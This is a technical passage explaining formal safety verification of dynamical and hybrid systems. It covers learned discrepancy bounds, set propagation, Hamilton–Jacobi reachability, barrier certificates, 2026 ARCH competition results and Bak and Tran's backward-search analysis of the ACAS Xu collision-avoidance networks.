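Another source is a *contraction metric*, a way of measuring distance under which all trajectories can be proved to move closer together. Duggirala and colleagues compared the options on an electrical circuit whose oscillations die away, and proving it safe took 70 runs with the Lipschitz bound and 10 with a contraction metric. In larger tests, C2E2 proved a two-variable model of a jet engine safe with 36 runs and a six-variable tracking system safe with 84, over horizons of 10 time units. These counts are far below 67⁶, so exponential growth in the number of runs is not inevitable.

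Islam, DeFrancisco and colleagues (2015), in *Model Checking Tap Withdrawal in C. Elegans*, applied the method of Fan and Mitra to a nonlinear model of nine neurons in a roundworm. When something taps the dish, the worm usually reverses, but it may speed up or do nothing. To find which electrical conductances lead to which response, they treated each unknown conductance as an extra state variable whose rate of change is 0, so a range of conductances became part of the initial set. Their guarantees cover every value in a range, for up to three conductances at once.

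Some calculations look like discrepancy functions but don't guarantee a bound for nonlinear systems. Donzé and Maler compute the *sensitivity* of a run, which measures how a tiny change in the start alters the later states. For linear systems, multiplying the sensitivity by the radius of the ball gives the exact width of the tube. For nonlinear systems, the result has an error proportional to the square of the radius, and their method doesn't calculate the size of that error. In the cubic system, the sensitivity along the run from 0 is e^(−t). A tube of initial radius 1.001 around that run covers all of setting A's starts and shrinks by this estimate, so the unsafe system would pass after one run. Donzé and Maler therefore require the balls to be small from the beginning when the system is nonlinear, which makes such mistakes less likely but still possible.

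### Bounds learned from runs

Engineers often have a simulator for a car or an engine but no equations they can analyse. *DRYVR* (Fan, Qi and colleagues, 2017) presents a program, DryVR, that learns a discrepancy function of the form |x − x′|·K·e^(γt) from the runs themselves. For each pair of recorded runs, the program divides the distance between them at each recorded moment by their starting distance. The logarithm of this ratio should never exceed γt + ln K, which is a straight line when plotted against time. DryVR chooses the lowest line at the horizon among those that lie on or above all the recorded points.

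DryVR comes with a guarantee for the line it learns. If the program draws at least (1/ε)·ln(1/δ) points independently, then with confidence 1 − δ the line fails for less than a fraction ε of all points. For ε = 1% and 95% confidence this is 300 points, the same as under the 3/N rule. However, the proof assumes the line was fixed before the points were drawn, whereas DryVR fits the line to the points. For a fitted line with two adjustable numbers, the formula from scenario optimisation gives about 470 points. The points aren't independent either, because they come from pairs of runs, and with 20 runs each run belongs to 19 of the 190 pairs.

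Fan and colleagues tested each learned function on 1,000 new runs. Functions learned from more than 10 runs were correct at 96% of the points, and those learned from more than 20 runs at over 99.9%. But their safety theorem requires the function to be correct everywhere. *PAC Model Checking of Black-Box Continuous-Time Dynamical Systems* (2020) criticizes the method for giving no measure of how likely the system is to be safe if the learned function isn't valid.

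This can go wrong in Setting A. Suppose an engineer makes 21 three-second runs, starting at −1, −0.9 and so on up to 1, and learns a bound from them.

1. The pair that separates most is 0.9 and 1. The run from 1 stays there while the run from 0.9 falls to 0.102, so their distance grows from 0.1 to 0.898, about ninefold.
2. The learned bound therefore never exceeds a factor of 9.
3. Each run has to cover the starts within 0.05 of its own, so the tubes have a radius of at most 0.45.
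4. The highest tube, around the run from 1, stays below 1.45, and the unsafe set begins at 2. The verdict is "safe".

The tubes cover the start 1.001, and the run from there actually reaches 2.27. The distance between this run and the one that starts at 1 grows more than 1,200-fold. Random starts would be unlikely to help, because there is a 99% chance that 20 of them would all miss the failing region.

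A learned bound can still be useful evidence. Fan, Qi and Mitra (2017), in *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning*, used DryVR to study two cars travelling at 30 metres per second when the one in front brakes. They split the possible gaps (40 to 50 metres) and reaction times (0.7 to 2.4 seconds) into 170 small boxes. For each box, DryVR either reported that no collision was possible or calculated a worst-case collision speed. That speed was 17.5 metres per second for the shortest gaps and slowest reactions. Weighting each box by its probability gave an expected worst-case speed of 2.86 metres per second. If the learned function is valid in a box, the result applies to every gap and reaction time in it, which random runs could never achieve.

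Better statistics can't solve this problem. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the steepest slope between any two points, so samples can only give a lower bound on it. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and uses a lower confidence bound instead. That bound approaches the true constant as the number of samples grows, but it can stay below it.

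The number of samples needed to estimate a function's steepest slope closely depends on the number of variables. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) considers the worst case, in which the function reaches its steepest slope at a single point. The chance of missing that slope by more than a tolerance δ is then at most 3·exp(−nκδ^(2d−1)), where n is the number of samples, d the number of variables and κ a constant that depends on d. For six variables and a tolerance of 0.1, δ^(2d−1) is 10⁻¹¹, so making this bound small takes on the order of 10¹¹/κ samples.

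*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes a common shortcut that uses extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs. The engineer takes the steepest slope from each of many batches of recorded pairs, fits a distribution with an upper limit to these slopes, and uses that limit as the Lipschitz constant. This works if the steep places look like more extreme versions of the places already sampled. In the altered cube, none of the slopes recorded along the 1,000 runs would be above 2, and nothing about them would suggest the slope of at least 34 inside the hidden tube.

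A derivation from the equations avoids the problem because it covers all the states at once. One line of algebra proves that 3x² − 1 is at most 2 for every x between −1 and 1, an uncountable set of states. For three copies of setting B, this bound and 67³ = 300,763 runs prove the system safe for one second. The same runs from a black box, with no such bound, would not prove safety, because a system with a hidden tube could also have produced them.

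## Calculating with whole sets of states

The proof for three copies of setting B combines 300,763 runs with a fact about the equations. An engineer who has the equations can leave out the runs. A program can apply the equations to a set of states and calculate a second set that contains every state the system can be in a moment later. *Set propagation* repeats this step from the initial set to the horizon, and the resulting sets together form an over-approximation of the reachable set. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) describes the method as numerical integration with sets in place of numbers.

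### One step of a linear system

The weight on a spring from the previous section follows dp/dt = v and dv/dt = −p, where p is position and v velocity. Suppose p starts between 0.9 and 1.1 and v between −0.1 and 0.1, and the weight must never reach position 1.2. For a step of 0.1 second, one pair of formulas carries every state forward:

new p = 0.9950p + 0.0998v, new v = −0.0998p + 0.9950v.

1. Represent the initial set. It contains every state (1, 0) + a·(0.1, 0) + b·(0, 0.1), where a and b can be anything from −1 to 1. A set in this form, a centre plus some vectors with weights between −1 and 1, is a *zonotope*.
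2. Map it through the step. Applying the formulas to the centre and to both vectors gives the centre (0.9950, −0.0998) and the vectors (0.0995, −0.0100) and (0.0100, 0.0995). By superposition, this zonotope is exactly the set of states after 0.1 second.
3. Cover the times in between. Take the smallest set that contains both zonotopes and every straight line between them. Trajectories curve, so they can bulge slightly out of it. The bulge is at most the step length squared, divided by 8, times the largest second derivative of the state. For the spring, the second derivative is as long as the state itself, which is at most 1.1045. Enlarging the set by 0.0014 in every direction is therefore enough.
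4. Repeat. The enlarged set covers all times from 0 to 0.1, so applying the formulas to it gives a set that covers 0.1 to 0.2, and so on. A full swing takes 63 steps.
5. Test every set against the unsafe set.

The formulas only rotate the plane of positions and velocities around (0, 0), so no set ever extends more than 1.106 from that point, and the weight never reaches 1.2.

Step 3 matters even when the time step is short. After 0.1 second the highest possible position is 1.10449, but the trajectory from (1.1, 0.1) reached 1.10454 slightly earlier. If the unsafe set began at 1.1045, a program that checked only the ends of time steps would miss the failure.

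The program enlarges each new set once more to account for disturbances. If gusts can change the velocity by up to 0.05 per second, they can move the state by at most 0.005 in one step, so enlarging the set by 0.005 covers every pattern of gusts within that limit.

### Shapes and the wrapping effect

No shape suits every operation. The table follows the comparison by Althoff and colleagues.

| Shape | Linear step | Adding a disturbance | Cutting off part of the set |
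|---|---|---|---|
| Box (a lower and an upper limit for each variable) | Adds extra states | Exact for box-shaped disturbances | Exact along an axis |
| Zonotope | Exact | Exact | Adds extra states |
| Polytope (any bounded convex set with flat faces) | Exact | Exact, but the cost can double with each variable | Exact |

Boxes are the simplest shape, but their sides must stay parallel to the axes, so they can't rotate with the set. If the spring starts from the square in which p and v both lie between −1 and 1, and each step covers an eighth of a full swing, then each step turns the set by 45 degrees. The smallest upright box around the turned square has sides √2 times as long. The next step turns this larger box, and the program must enclose that in a still larger one. After eight steps the weight has completed its swing and the true set is the original square again, but the computed box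 is (√2)⁸ = 16 times as wide. This growth is called the *wrapping effect*.

Shorter steps make the result less accurate here, although they usually make numerical results more accurate. With 64 steps per swing, the box ends up 300 times too wide, and as the steps shrink further the factor approaches e^(2π), about 535. The mixed-monotone calculation in the previous section, which gave limits of ±2.19 after an eighth of a swing, is the limiting case as the step length goes to zero.

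A zonotope avoids the problem because turning its vectors turns the set exactly. However, each step's disturbance adds new vectors, so the list keeps growing. To save time, programs replace a long list with a shorter one whose set encloses the original, which causes wrapping again. For linear systems, Althoff and colleagues describe a method that carries the initial set and a single step's disturbance forward separately, then adds up the results at the end. The program never applies the formulas to the growing sum, so it doesn't need to shorten the list.

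### Nonlinear systems

In a nonlinear system, no single set of formulas like these carries every state forward. A common approach replaces the equation near the current set with a linear one and treats the difference as a disturbance. One step of 0.1 second on the cubic system, starting from the interval [0.7, 0.9], goes like this:

1. Guess that x stays between 0.66 and 0.9 during the step.
2. Approximate the equation around 0.8: x³ − x = −0.288 + 0.92(x − 0.8) + r, where r is the error.
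3. Bound the error. By Taylor's theorem, r = 3z(x − 0.8)² for some z between x and 0.8. In the guessed region r is therefore between 0 and 3 × 0.9 × 0.14², or 0.053.
4. Solve the linear equation for the lowest and highest start and the extreme values of r. After 0.1 second, x is between 0.6602 and 0.8850.
5. Since x falls throughout the step, it has stayed inside the guessed region, so the guess was justified.

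The exact formula gives [0.6635, 0.8816], so the computed interval is about 3% too wide. The error r grows with the square of the set's width, so halving the width cuts the error to a quarter. Programs split large sets for this reason, but halving a set along each of ten variables produces 1,024 pieces.

*Taylor models* follow the curvature instead. A Taylor model is a polynomial in the initial state plus an interval for the remaining error. For the same step it is

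x after 0.1 s = 0.9x₀ + 0.1x₀³ + e, with e between −0.0027 and −0.0002.

This puts x between 0.6616 and 0.8827, which is closer to the true range. With several variables, the polynomial can also describe bent sets that no zonotope fits. Flow*, which calculated the insulin bounds, and JuliaReach both work this way.

### Safe, unsafe or undecided

Exact runs bound the reachable set from inside, because the system can reach every state on them, while set propagation bounds it from outside. For the spring that starts in the square from −1 to 1, the highest position within an eighth of a swing is √2, or about 1.4142. The best of a thousand random runs typically reaches about 1.36. Set propagation in eight steps, with the sets enlarged to cover the times between steps, gives an upper bound of 1.416. The two bounds leave the question of safety open if the unsafe set begins between them.

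| Unsafe from position | Truth | A thousand random runs | Set propagation, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | Unsafe | 96% chance of finding a failure | Overlap |
| 1.40 | Unsafe | 5% chance | Overlap |
| 1.415 | Safe | No failure to find | Overlap |
| 1.50 | Safe | No failure to find | Proof of safety |

The set calculation finds an overlap in each of the first three rows, so it cannot decide any of them on its own. In the third row, the overlap is *spurious*, meaning that it contains only extra states. Concluding "unsafe" requires a further check, such as the confirmed runs that CORA uses.

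The usual response to an overlap is to repeat the calculation more precisely. With 16 steps instead of eight, the bound for the spring falls to 1.4147, which proves the third row safe. Althoff, Carraro and colleagues (2026) describe the same tactic in their report on the linear-systems category of the ARCH competition. JuliaReach began with steps of 0.01, halved them whenever the result was inconclusive, and stopped once they fell below 0.00001. More precision cannot settle the second row, because there the system can actually reach the unsafe states, as a run from the corner (1, 1) shows.

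### Following the switches

In a hybrid system, the program has to follow both the motion within each mode and the switches between modes:

1. Propagate the set within the current mode.
2. Cut out the part of each computed set that meets the condition for a switch.
3. Apply any sudden change that comes with the switch, such as resetting a clock, and start a new propagation from the result in the new mode.
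4. Skip any new starting set that lies inside one already explored, and stop when none are left.

Different starting states reach the switching condition at different times, so several consecutive sets usually overlap it. If ten overlap it, the next mode has ten starting sets. If this happens at every switch, there are 100 starting sets after the second switch and a million after the sixth. Programs therefore merge the starting sets into one enclosing set, which adds extra states at every switch and causes its own wrapping effect.

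Most simulators switch as soon as the condition holds. According to Althoff and colleagues, most set-based programs allow the switch at any moment while the condition holds. These possibilities include the simulator's behaviour, so a proof of safety still applies to it, though the proof may be harder to obtain.

Following every switch is useful when random runs rarely enter a dangerous mode. Chen and Sankaranarayanan describe a system with four modes in which only 6 of 5,000 random runs entered one particular mode. They also report more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations revealed no violation, although a more exhaustive method found one quite easily.

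### Working backwards from the unsafe set

A program can also start from the unsafe set and run time in reverse to find every state that leads there. In setting A with a three-second horizon, the reversed equation dx/dt = x − x³ carries the state from 2 down to 1.00093 in three seconds, so every state from 1.00093 upwards leads to failure within three seconds. This backward set overlaps the initial set from 1.00093 to 1.001, so the system is unsafe, and the starts in the overlap are exactly the ones that fail. The forward set, [−1, 2.27], doesn't show which starts fail.

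The drawback of calculating backwards is that numerical errors grow wherever trajectories converge as time runs forwards, because those trajectories spread apart when time runs backwards. Near 0 in the cubic system, a backward calculation multiplies any error by about 2.7 every second. Mitchell points out that this does the most harm in the systems best suited to forward calculation.

Mitchell also proves that the direction of calculation matters when the question is whether some controller could keep the system safe. In his example, a point moves right at speed 1 toward an obstacle while a controller moves it up or down at a speed of up to 1. The controller should steer up from starts above the middle and down from starts below it. A forward calculation can find the states that, whatever the controller does, the system reaches from at least one start. Finding such a state inside the obstacle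 doesn't prove that a collision is unavoidable from any particular start, because a different start may hit the obstacle under each choice of steering. The backward calculation considers each start separately and always gives the right answer.

*Hamilton–Jacobi* methods do this by giving every state a value, which is the smallest margin from the unsafe set that the trajectory from that state will have before the horizon. This is the score that a falsification tool gives to one run, calculated for all states at once. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) explains the version with inputs, in which the controller maximizes the margin and the disturbance minimizes it. If the value is zero or less, no choice of control can guarantee safety from that state.

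To calculate the values, a program lays a grid over the states. At the horizon, the value of each state is its own margin. The program then works backward in small time steps. At each step, a state's new value is roughly the smaller of its own margin and the value of the state it will move to next. The program interpolates the values between grid points, so the computed boundary between safe and unsafe states is approximate, and a strict proof has to allow for the grid's error.

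The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million points and six need a trillion, or eight terabytes at eight bytes per point. In 2007 Mitchell put the practical limit at about four variables. According to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), the limit is now typically five or six.

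The method works well within that limit. Lin and colleagues analysed an aircraft that uses a camera to follow a runway's centreline and must not drift 10 metres to either side. Each calculation used three variables and about a million grid points, and took at most two seconds on a graphics processor. The analysis showed that the aircraft was safe as long as the camera system's errors stayed within limits that covered 99.68% of the errors in the test data.

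They also studied a rover that avoids obstacles while misjudging its own position by a bounded amount. They simulated 10,000 random runs from every grid point, and the estimate of which states were unsafe hardly changed after the first 1,000. It still missed many unsafe states that the Hamilton–Jacobi calculation found, probably because random errors partly cancel out while the worst errors all push the same way. On a simpler version of the rover, a set-propagation program called NNV overestimated the unsafe region by a factor of 1.9 to 3.2. NNV enclosed the set of states in boxes at every step, and the excess grew with the time horizon, as wrapping error does.

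Neural networks can store the values without a grid. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, 2026) reports accurate results on test problems with up to 80 variables. But as *ConDR* (2026) explains, such a network gives the exact values only if its error in the underlying equation is zero at every state. A real control system that relies on the network therefore needs some protection against the network's errors.

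### Barrier certificates

A different kind of proof avoids calculating reachable sets at all. Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, use a function B of the state whose zero level separates the unsafe set from every trajectory. *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018) gives these conditions for B:

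1. B is zero or negative at every initial state.
2. B is positive at every unsafe state.
3. At every state where B is exactly 0, B is decreasing, so dB/dt < 0.

The chain rule gives the rate dB/dt in condition 3. With one variable, the rate is f(x) times the slope of B, so we can calculate it from the equation without computing a trajectory.

Suppose some trajectory led from an initial state to an unsafe one. B would change continuously along it from zero or less to a positive value, so at some moment B would be 0 and then become positive. But by condition 3, B is falling at that moment and is negative just afterwards, which is a contradiction. This argument applies to every initial state and to trajectories of any duration.

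Condition 3 has to be a strict inequality. Suppose a state moves right at constant speed, dx/dt = 1, with starts at −1 or below and unsafe states at 1 or above. The function B = x³ satisfies the first two conditions, and it would satisfy a non-strict version of the third because its rate of change at x = 0 is 3x² = 0. Yet every trajectory reaches the unsafe set. *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) attributes to Prajna and colleagues an alternative condition that allows dB/dt to be zero but not positive anywhere in the region under study.

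Setting B has a short proof of this kind. Let V = x². By the chain rule,

dV/dt = 2x(x³ − x) = −2x²(1 − x²),

which is negative whenever |x| is between 0 and 1. V is at most 0.81 on the initial set and at least 1 on the unsafe set, so choose a level between them and let B = V − 0.9. Then B is at most −0.09 on the initial set and at least 0.1 on the unsafe set. Where B = 0, its rate of change is −2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.18. All three conditions hold, so setting B is safe forever. The proof from evenly spaced runs and a slope bound needed 198,239 runs to cover five seconds.

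The states where B is zero or negative form the interval from −0.949 to 0.949. *Safe Reach Set Computation via Neural Barrier Certificates* (2024) points out that such a set always over-approximates the reachable set. The certificate also holds if a disturbance w is added to the rate x³ − x, as long as w stays below 0.094 in size, because B still decreases at both ends of the interval however w varies within that limit. With random disturbances, a certificate can instead give an upper bound on the probability of reaching the unsafe set, as *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* shows.

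The spring needs the alternative condition. The quantity p² + v² never changes, because its rate of change is 2pv − 2vp = 0. Let B = p² + v² − 2.001. If position and velocity both start between −1 and 1, p² + v² is at most 2, so B is negative. At position 1.415 or beyond, p² + v² is at least 2.002, so B is positive. The weight therefore never reaches 1.415, however long it swings. Set propagation in eight steps left this case undecided.

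The same kind of reasoning can beat set propagation on hard numerical problems. One problem in the ARCH competition's nonlinear category (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto et al., 2026) involves a chemical reaction with three concentrations and very different reaction speeds. The concentrations' rates of change add up to zero, so the sum of the concentrations is constant. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover, proved this for every choice of reaction speeds in 0.2 seconds. Four set-based programs had to keep the computed sum within a narrow band over 40 time units, and took between 25 seconds and nearly two hours for each choice of speeds.

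### Finding a certificate

Guessing x² is easy in one dimension, but most systems need a search. In *sum-of-squares programming*, the engineer fixes the form of B, such as a polynomial of degree 4 with unknown coefficients. Each condition then says that some polynomial must not be negative on some set. A sum of squares is never negative, so the program looks for coefficients that let it write the conditions in terms of squares. For setting B the result is simple:

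- On the initial set, 0.81 − x² is not negative, and −B = 0.09 + (0.81 − x²).
- On the unsafe set, x² − 1 is not negative, and B = 0.1 + (x² − 1).
- Between −1 and 1, 1 − x² is not negative, and −dB/dt = 2x² · (1 − x²).

Anyone can confirm these three lines by multiplying out the brackets. For larger problems, a numerical solver finds the coefficients and rounds them, which can invalidate the proof. The program PRoTECT found a certificate for a pair of coupled oscillators in the 2026 competition, but Geretti and colleagues note that it is valid only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁷.

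A failed search for a certificate doesn't show that the system is unsafe, because one of a higher degree or a different form may exist. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) notes that every safe system has a certificate of the kind it uses. Its definition assumes that the initial and unsafe sets are closed and bounded.

A neural network can take the place of the polynomial. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020) describes a method that alternates between two programs. The first trains a network to meet the conditions at sampled states. The second searches the whole region for a state that violates them and adds any it finds to the samples for the next round of training. The proof is complete only when the second program has shown that no such state exists.

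The second program is necessary because sampled states have the same gaps as sampled runs. The altered cube, for example, has a hidden tube of radius 0.008 running out to the unsafe set. In the original system, B = x² − 0.9 decreases everywhere on the slice of the cube where x = 0.949. In the altered system, x grows at 0.1 per second on the tube's axis, so B rises there. The tube takes up only about one part in 18,000 of the slice, so a thousand random states on the slice would all miss it about 95% of the time, and B would wrongly pass as a certificate.

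To rule this out, a checking program can bound dB/dt over whole boxes of states, splitting any box where the bound is too loose. This also calculates with sets, but it needs no time steps, so errors don't build up along a trajectory. It does need the system's equations, whereas *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025) works from recorded trajectories and assumes that dB/dt has a Lipschitz constant. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses sets of states while training the neural barrier certificate.

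### System sizes in the 2026 competition

Set-based methods can handle some very large linear systems. The biggest problem that Althoff, Carraro and colleagues describe models heat flow through a block, with one variable for each point of a three-dimensional mesh. CORA solved it with 125,000 variables in 20 minutes. JuliaReach took 53 minutes, and managed it only by checking the states at separate time steps. Neither solved the version with a million variables, whose matrix would fill eight terabytes if stored in full. Chen and Sankaranarayanan mention an earlier method that handled more than a billion variables by exploiting how few of them interact and how little the safety question depends on most of them.

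The organisers also generate linear problems at random, so that developers can't tune their programs to them. They place the unsafe sets right next to the reachable set, so a loose calculation fails. CORA solved the problems at all six sizes, including the largest, with 5,000 variables, in 27 seconds. JuliaReach got no result for 500 variables or more.

Switches can make a small system harder to analyze than a large one. A model of one spacecraft approaching another has only four variables, but it can switch to an abort at any moment in the first 240 minutes. CORA took 239 seconds to analyze it, and JuliaReach got no result. JuliaReach took only 0.1 seconds on a model of a car brake that switches 1,001 times, because those switches come at fixed times.

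CORA also proved safety for unlimited time in one linear problem, where three vehicles drive in a line and repeatedly lose and regain radio contact. CORA enlarged the computed set at 50 seconds by 1% and showed that the system later returns inside the enlarged set. The sets already computed therefore cover everything reachable after that.

Nonlinear problems are much smaller. The table gives the computing times in seconds for five of the seven problems that Geretti and colleagues describe. A dash means the program gave no result.

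| Problem | Variables | JuliaReach | CORA | DynIbex | Ariadne | PRoTECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car avoiding collisions in traffic | 10 | 32 | 152 | 573 | – | – |
| Two coupled oscillators | 5 | 0.4 | 571 | 1,028 | – | 338 |
| Enzyme reactions, largest initial set | 7 | 0.9 | 248 | 1,820 | 299 | 4.4 |
| Spacecraft approach with switches | 4 | 61 | 37 | 141 | – | – |
| Power grid after a fault | 15, plus 27 algebraic equations | – | 299 | – | – | – |

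PRoTECT is the only one of these five that searches for barrier certificates. Its result for the enzymes covers unlimited time, while the others stop after 20 time units. It accepts only polynomial equations and can't handle switches, which rules out most of the other problems.

The size of the initial set matters as much as the number of variables. For the oscillators, CORA had to split the initial set into 13 pieces, and DynIbex kept bisecting it until it had made 363 calculations. In the enzyme problem, each variable starts within 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 of a central value. At the end, DynIbex's range for one of the concentrations was 0.01 wide for the smallest initial set and 2.07 wide for the largest, even after splitting the largest into 64 pieces. JuliaReach's range grew only from 0.003 to 0.031.

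## Both methods applied to the same system

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022), Bak and Tran analyzed a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft in two ways under the same assumptions. They searched for failures using sets of states, and they ran 300 million random simulations.

The system, ACAS Xu, advises one aircraft (the ownship) how to turn to avoid another (the intruder). Its designers worked out the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a very large table. Researchers then trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in about a thousandth of the space. Once a second, the controller picks one of the networks based on its last advisory and the time left until the two aircraft are at the same height. The network's inputs are the intruder's distance, direction and relative heading, and both aircraft's speeds.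 Its output is one of five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn), or a turn to the left or right at 1.5 (weak) or 3 (strong) degrees per second.

The initial set contains every state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart. The ownship may fly at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at 0 to 1,200, in any direction. The unsafe set contains the states in which the two aircraft are at the same height and less than 500 feet apart.

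Bak and Tran assumed conditions that favor the system. The intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows every advisory immediately and exactly. Earlier simulations with sensor and control errors had put the probability of a near collision at about one in 10,000, but they didn't show whether the errors or the system itself caused the near collisions. Under Bak and Tran's assumptions, any near collision must be caused by the system.

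### Rounding the state and searching backwards

The ownship turns at a constant rate during the one second between advisories. If the state consists of both aircraft's positions and velocities, their motion over that second is linear, so a program can compute exactly the states one second before or after any in a given set. The neural network is harder to analyze because its output depends on the state in a complicated way.

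Bak and Tran get around this with *state quantisation*, which means rounding the state before the network sees it. With a 500-foot grid, for example, an intruder 10,120 feet to the east counts as 10,250 feet to the east, the middle of its grid cell. Headings and speeds are rounded in the same way. All the states in one cell produce the same advisory, so running the network once gives the advisory for the whole cell. The method works for a network of any size or design.

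The search starts from collisions and works backwards:

1. Divide the unsafe set into pieces. Bak and Tran used 4 squares of position, 11 ranges of ownship speed, 12 ranges of intruder speed, 240 ranges of heading, 5 possibilities for the last advisory and 2 for the vertical motion. That makes 1,267,200 pieces.
2. Take one piece and run the motion backwards for one second under its last advisory. This gives the exact set of states from which the aircraft could have come.
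3. List the grid cells that this set overlaps. Run the network on each cell, once for each advisory that might have come before, and keep only the cells where it outputs the advisory assumed in step 2.
4. Go back another second from whatever remains, and continue.
5. If nothing remains, no trajectory of the rounded system leads to that piece. If a remaining cell lies entirely beyond 60,760 feet, the search has found a path from an initial state to a collision.

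If every piece runs out of predecessors, the rounded system is safe. Any trajectory that ended in a collision would end in one of the pieces, and every earlier state on it would pass the test in step 3.

A path found in step 5 is a failure of the rounded system, but the original system might not fail. Bak and Tran take an initial state from the path and simulate the original system from there, without rounding. If that run doesn't fail, they halve one of the grid spacings and search again. They prove that this procedure eventually ends in either a proof that the rounded system is safe or a counterexample for the original.

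### Counterexamples within a minute

The search usually found a path in less than a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors, and the original system failed from the same initial states.

In one of these cases the ownship flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The controller begins a right turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but 56 seconds later the aircraft are 309 feet apart. Bak and Tran suggest that the system may need a longer range, or an advisory that forbids turning.

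Another case is worse, because the system causes the collision. The intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second while the ownship flies at 114. Based on their starting positions and velocities, the aircraft would pass about 4,250 feet apart if both flew straight. Instead, the controller turns the ownship right for 54 seconds, into the intruder's path, until they are 254 feet apart. Bak and Tran think this case shows a weakness in the usual way of judging such systems, which compares the number of near collisions with and without the system over many simulated encounters. A system can do well on that measure and still cause collisions that would not have happened without it.

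A third case involves an intruder flying at only 390 feet per second. The controller expresses the intruder's direction as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees, so when the intruder passes directly behind the ownship, the angle jumps from one end of the range to the other. The advisory then changes from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, and a near collision follows. Bak and Tran think the jump is the likely cause. The aircraft move smoothly throughout, so the argument that nature is continuous doesn't rule out abrupt changes in a controller like this one.

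### 300 million random runs

For comparison, Bak and Tran simulated random encounters under the same ideal assumptions. They chose batches of 1.5 million runs because an earlier evaluation of the networks had used that number. Each run began with the aircraft 60,760 to 63,160 feet apart, with all directions and speeds equally likely. They ran 100 batches with the aircraft in level flight at the same height, and another 100 in which the aircraft started at different heights and converged after 25 to 160 seconds.

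| | Level flight | Converging heights |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per batch, on average | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Failure rate | 1 in 88,000 runs | 1 in 21 million runs |
| Chance that a batch finds no failure | 1 in 26 million | 93% |
| Fastest ownship in a failure, random runs | 452.3 ft/s | 343.0 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship in a failure, backward search | 881.6 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |

The 93% comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes how many rare, independent events occur in a large number of trials. If the average is 0.07 per batch, the probability of none is

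e^(−0.07) ≈ 0.93.

An average of 0.07 failures per batch over 100 batches means only seven failures in 150 million runs, so the true average is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.14, which puts the chance of a batch with no failures between 87% and 97%. An engineer who made one batch of 1.5 million runs with converging heights would therefore probably have seen no failure, even though the system is unsafe. By the 3/N rule, the engineer could correctly have reported a failure rate of at most two in a million.

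Random runs find so few failures partly because most encounters are harmless. From 62,000 feet away, a circle of radius 500 feet around the ownship spans only 0.92 of the 360 degrees of possible relative heading for the intruder. Only about one random encounter in 390 would therefore bring the aircraft that close if neither of them turned. If their heights are converging, they must also reach the same height in the second they come that close. The backward search avoids harmless encounters because it starts from collisions.

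The failures that the random runs did find are also misleading, because they could lead an engineer to think that only slow ownships are in danger. In the level-flight failures, the ownship's average speed was 133 feet per second and the intruder's was 998. About 100 million of the 150 million level-flight runs had an ownship faster than 452.3 feet per second, and none of them failed, but the backward search found a failure with the ownship at 881.6. With converging heights, no random failure had an ownship faster than 343.0, but the backward search found one at 964.1.

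Bak and Tran compared their search only with uniform random runs. A guided search that tried to reduce the distance between the aircraft might have done better than random runs, but it could not have provided the proof that Bak and Tran obtained next.

### A proof for fast ownships

Since most of the failures involved a slow ownship, Bak and Tran restricted its speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They also halved the grid spacing for positions and speeds, which gave about 3.7 million pieces. After 32 minutes, the search ran out of predecessors for every piece. The rounded system is therefore safe for any ownship speed in that range, any intruder speed up to 1,200 feet per second and any direction of approach.

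The search found a path to a collision for ownship speeds from 950 to 1,000 feet per second. Refining the grid led to the counterexample at 964.1 feet per second, so the 1,000 limit could not be much lower.

This proof covers only the controller with rounding, so the original networks could still fail at a state inside some cell. Builders could remove this gap by including the rounding step in the product. Bak and Tran suggest that certification could use this approach, though performance would usually be slightly worse.

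The search also checks for collisions only once per second, so two aircraft flying head-on at 1,000 feet per second each could pass through the danger zone between two checks. Enlarging the sets to cover the times between checks, as set propagation does, would fix this, but the study doesn't do so.

The results also depend on ideal assumptions, but a real intruder may turn and a real pilot may react late. The networks are research versions of an early prototype, so neither the failures nor the proof applies to later versions of ACAS Xu.

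Even so, the search was efficient for a set-based method. Bak and Tran mention an earlier proof that took 227 processor-hours for a simpler system, with smaller networks and both aircraft at fixed speeds. At the same fixed speeds, Bak and Tran's method proved the larger networks safe, with rounding, in 60.6 seconds. Even if all 128 virtual processors were busy throughout, that is about two processor-hours.

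### Checking a network on its own

Most research on the ACAS Xu networks leaves out the aircraft and checks properties of a single network evaluation, for example whether the output is always a turn when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Researchers call these properties *open-loop*. An open-loop property can hold while the closed loop is unsafe, because it doesn't cover what the aircraft does next. In the tail-chase case above, each turn might look reasonable, but together the turns steer the ownship into the intruder's path.

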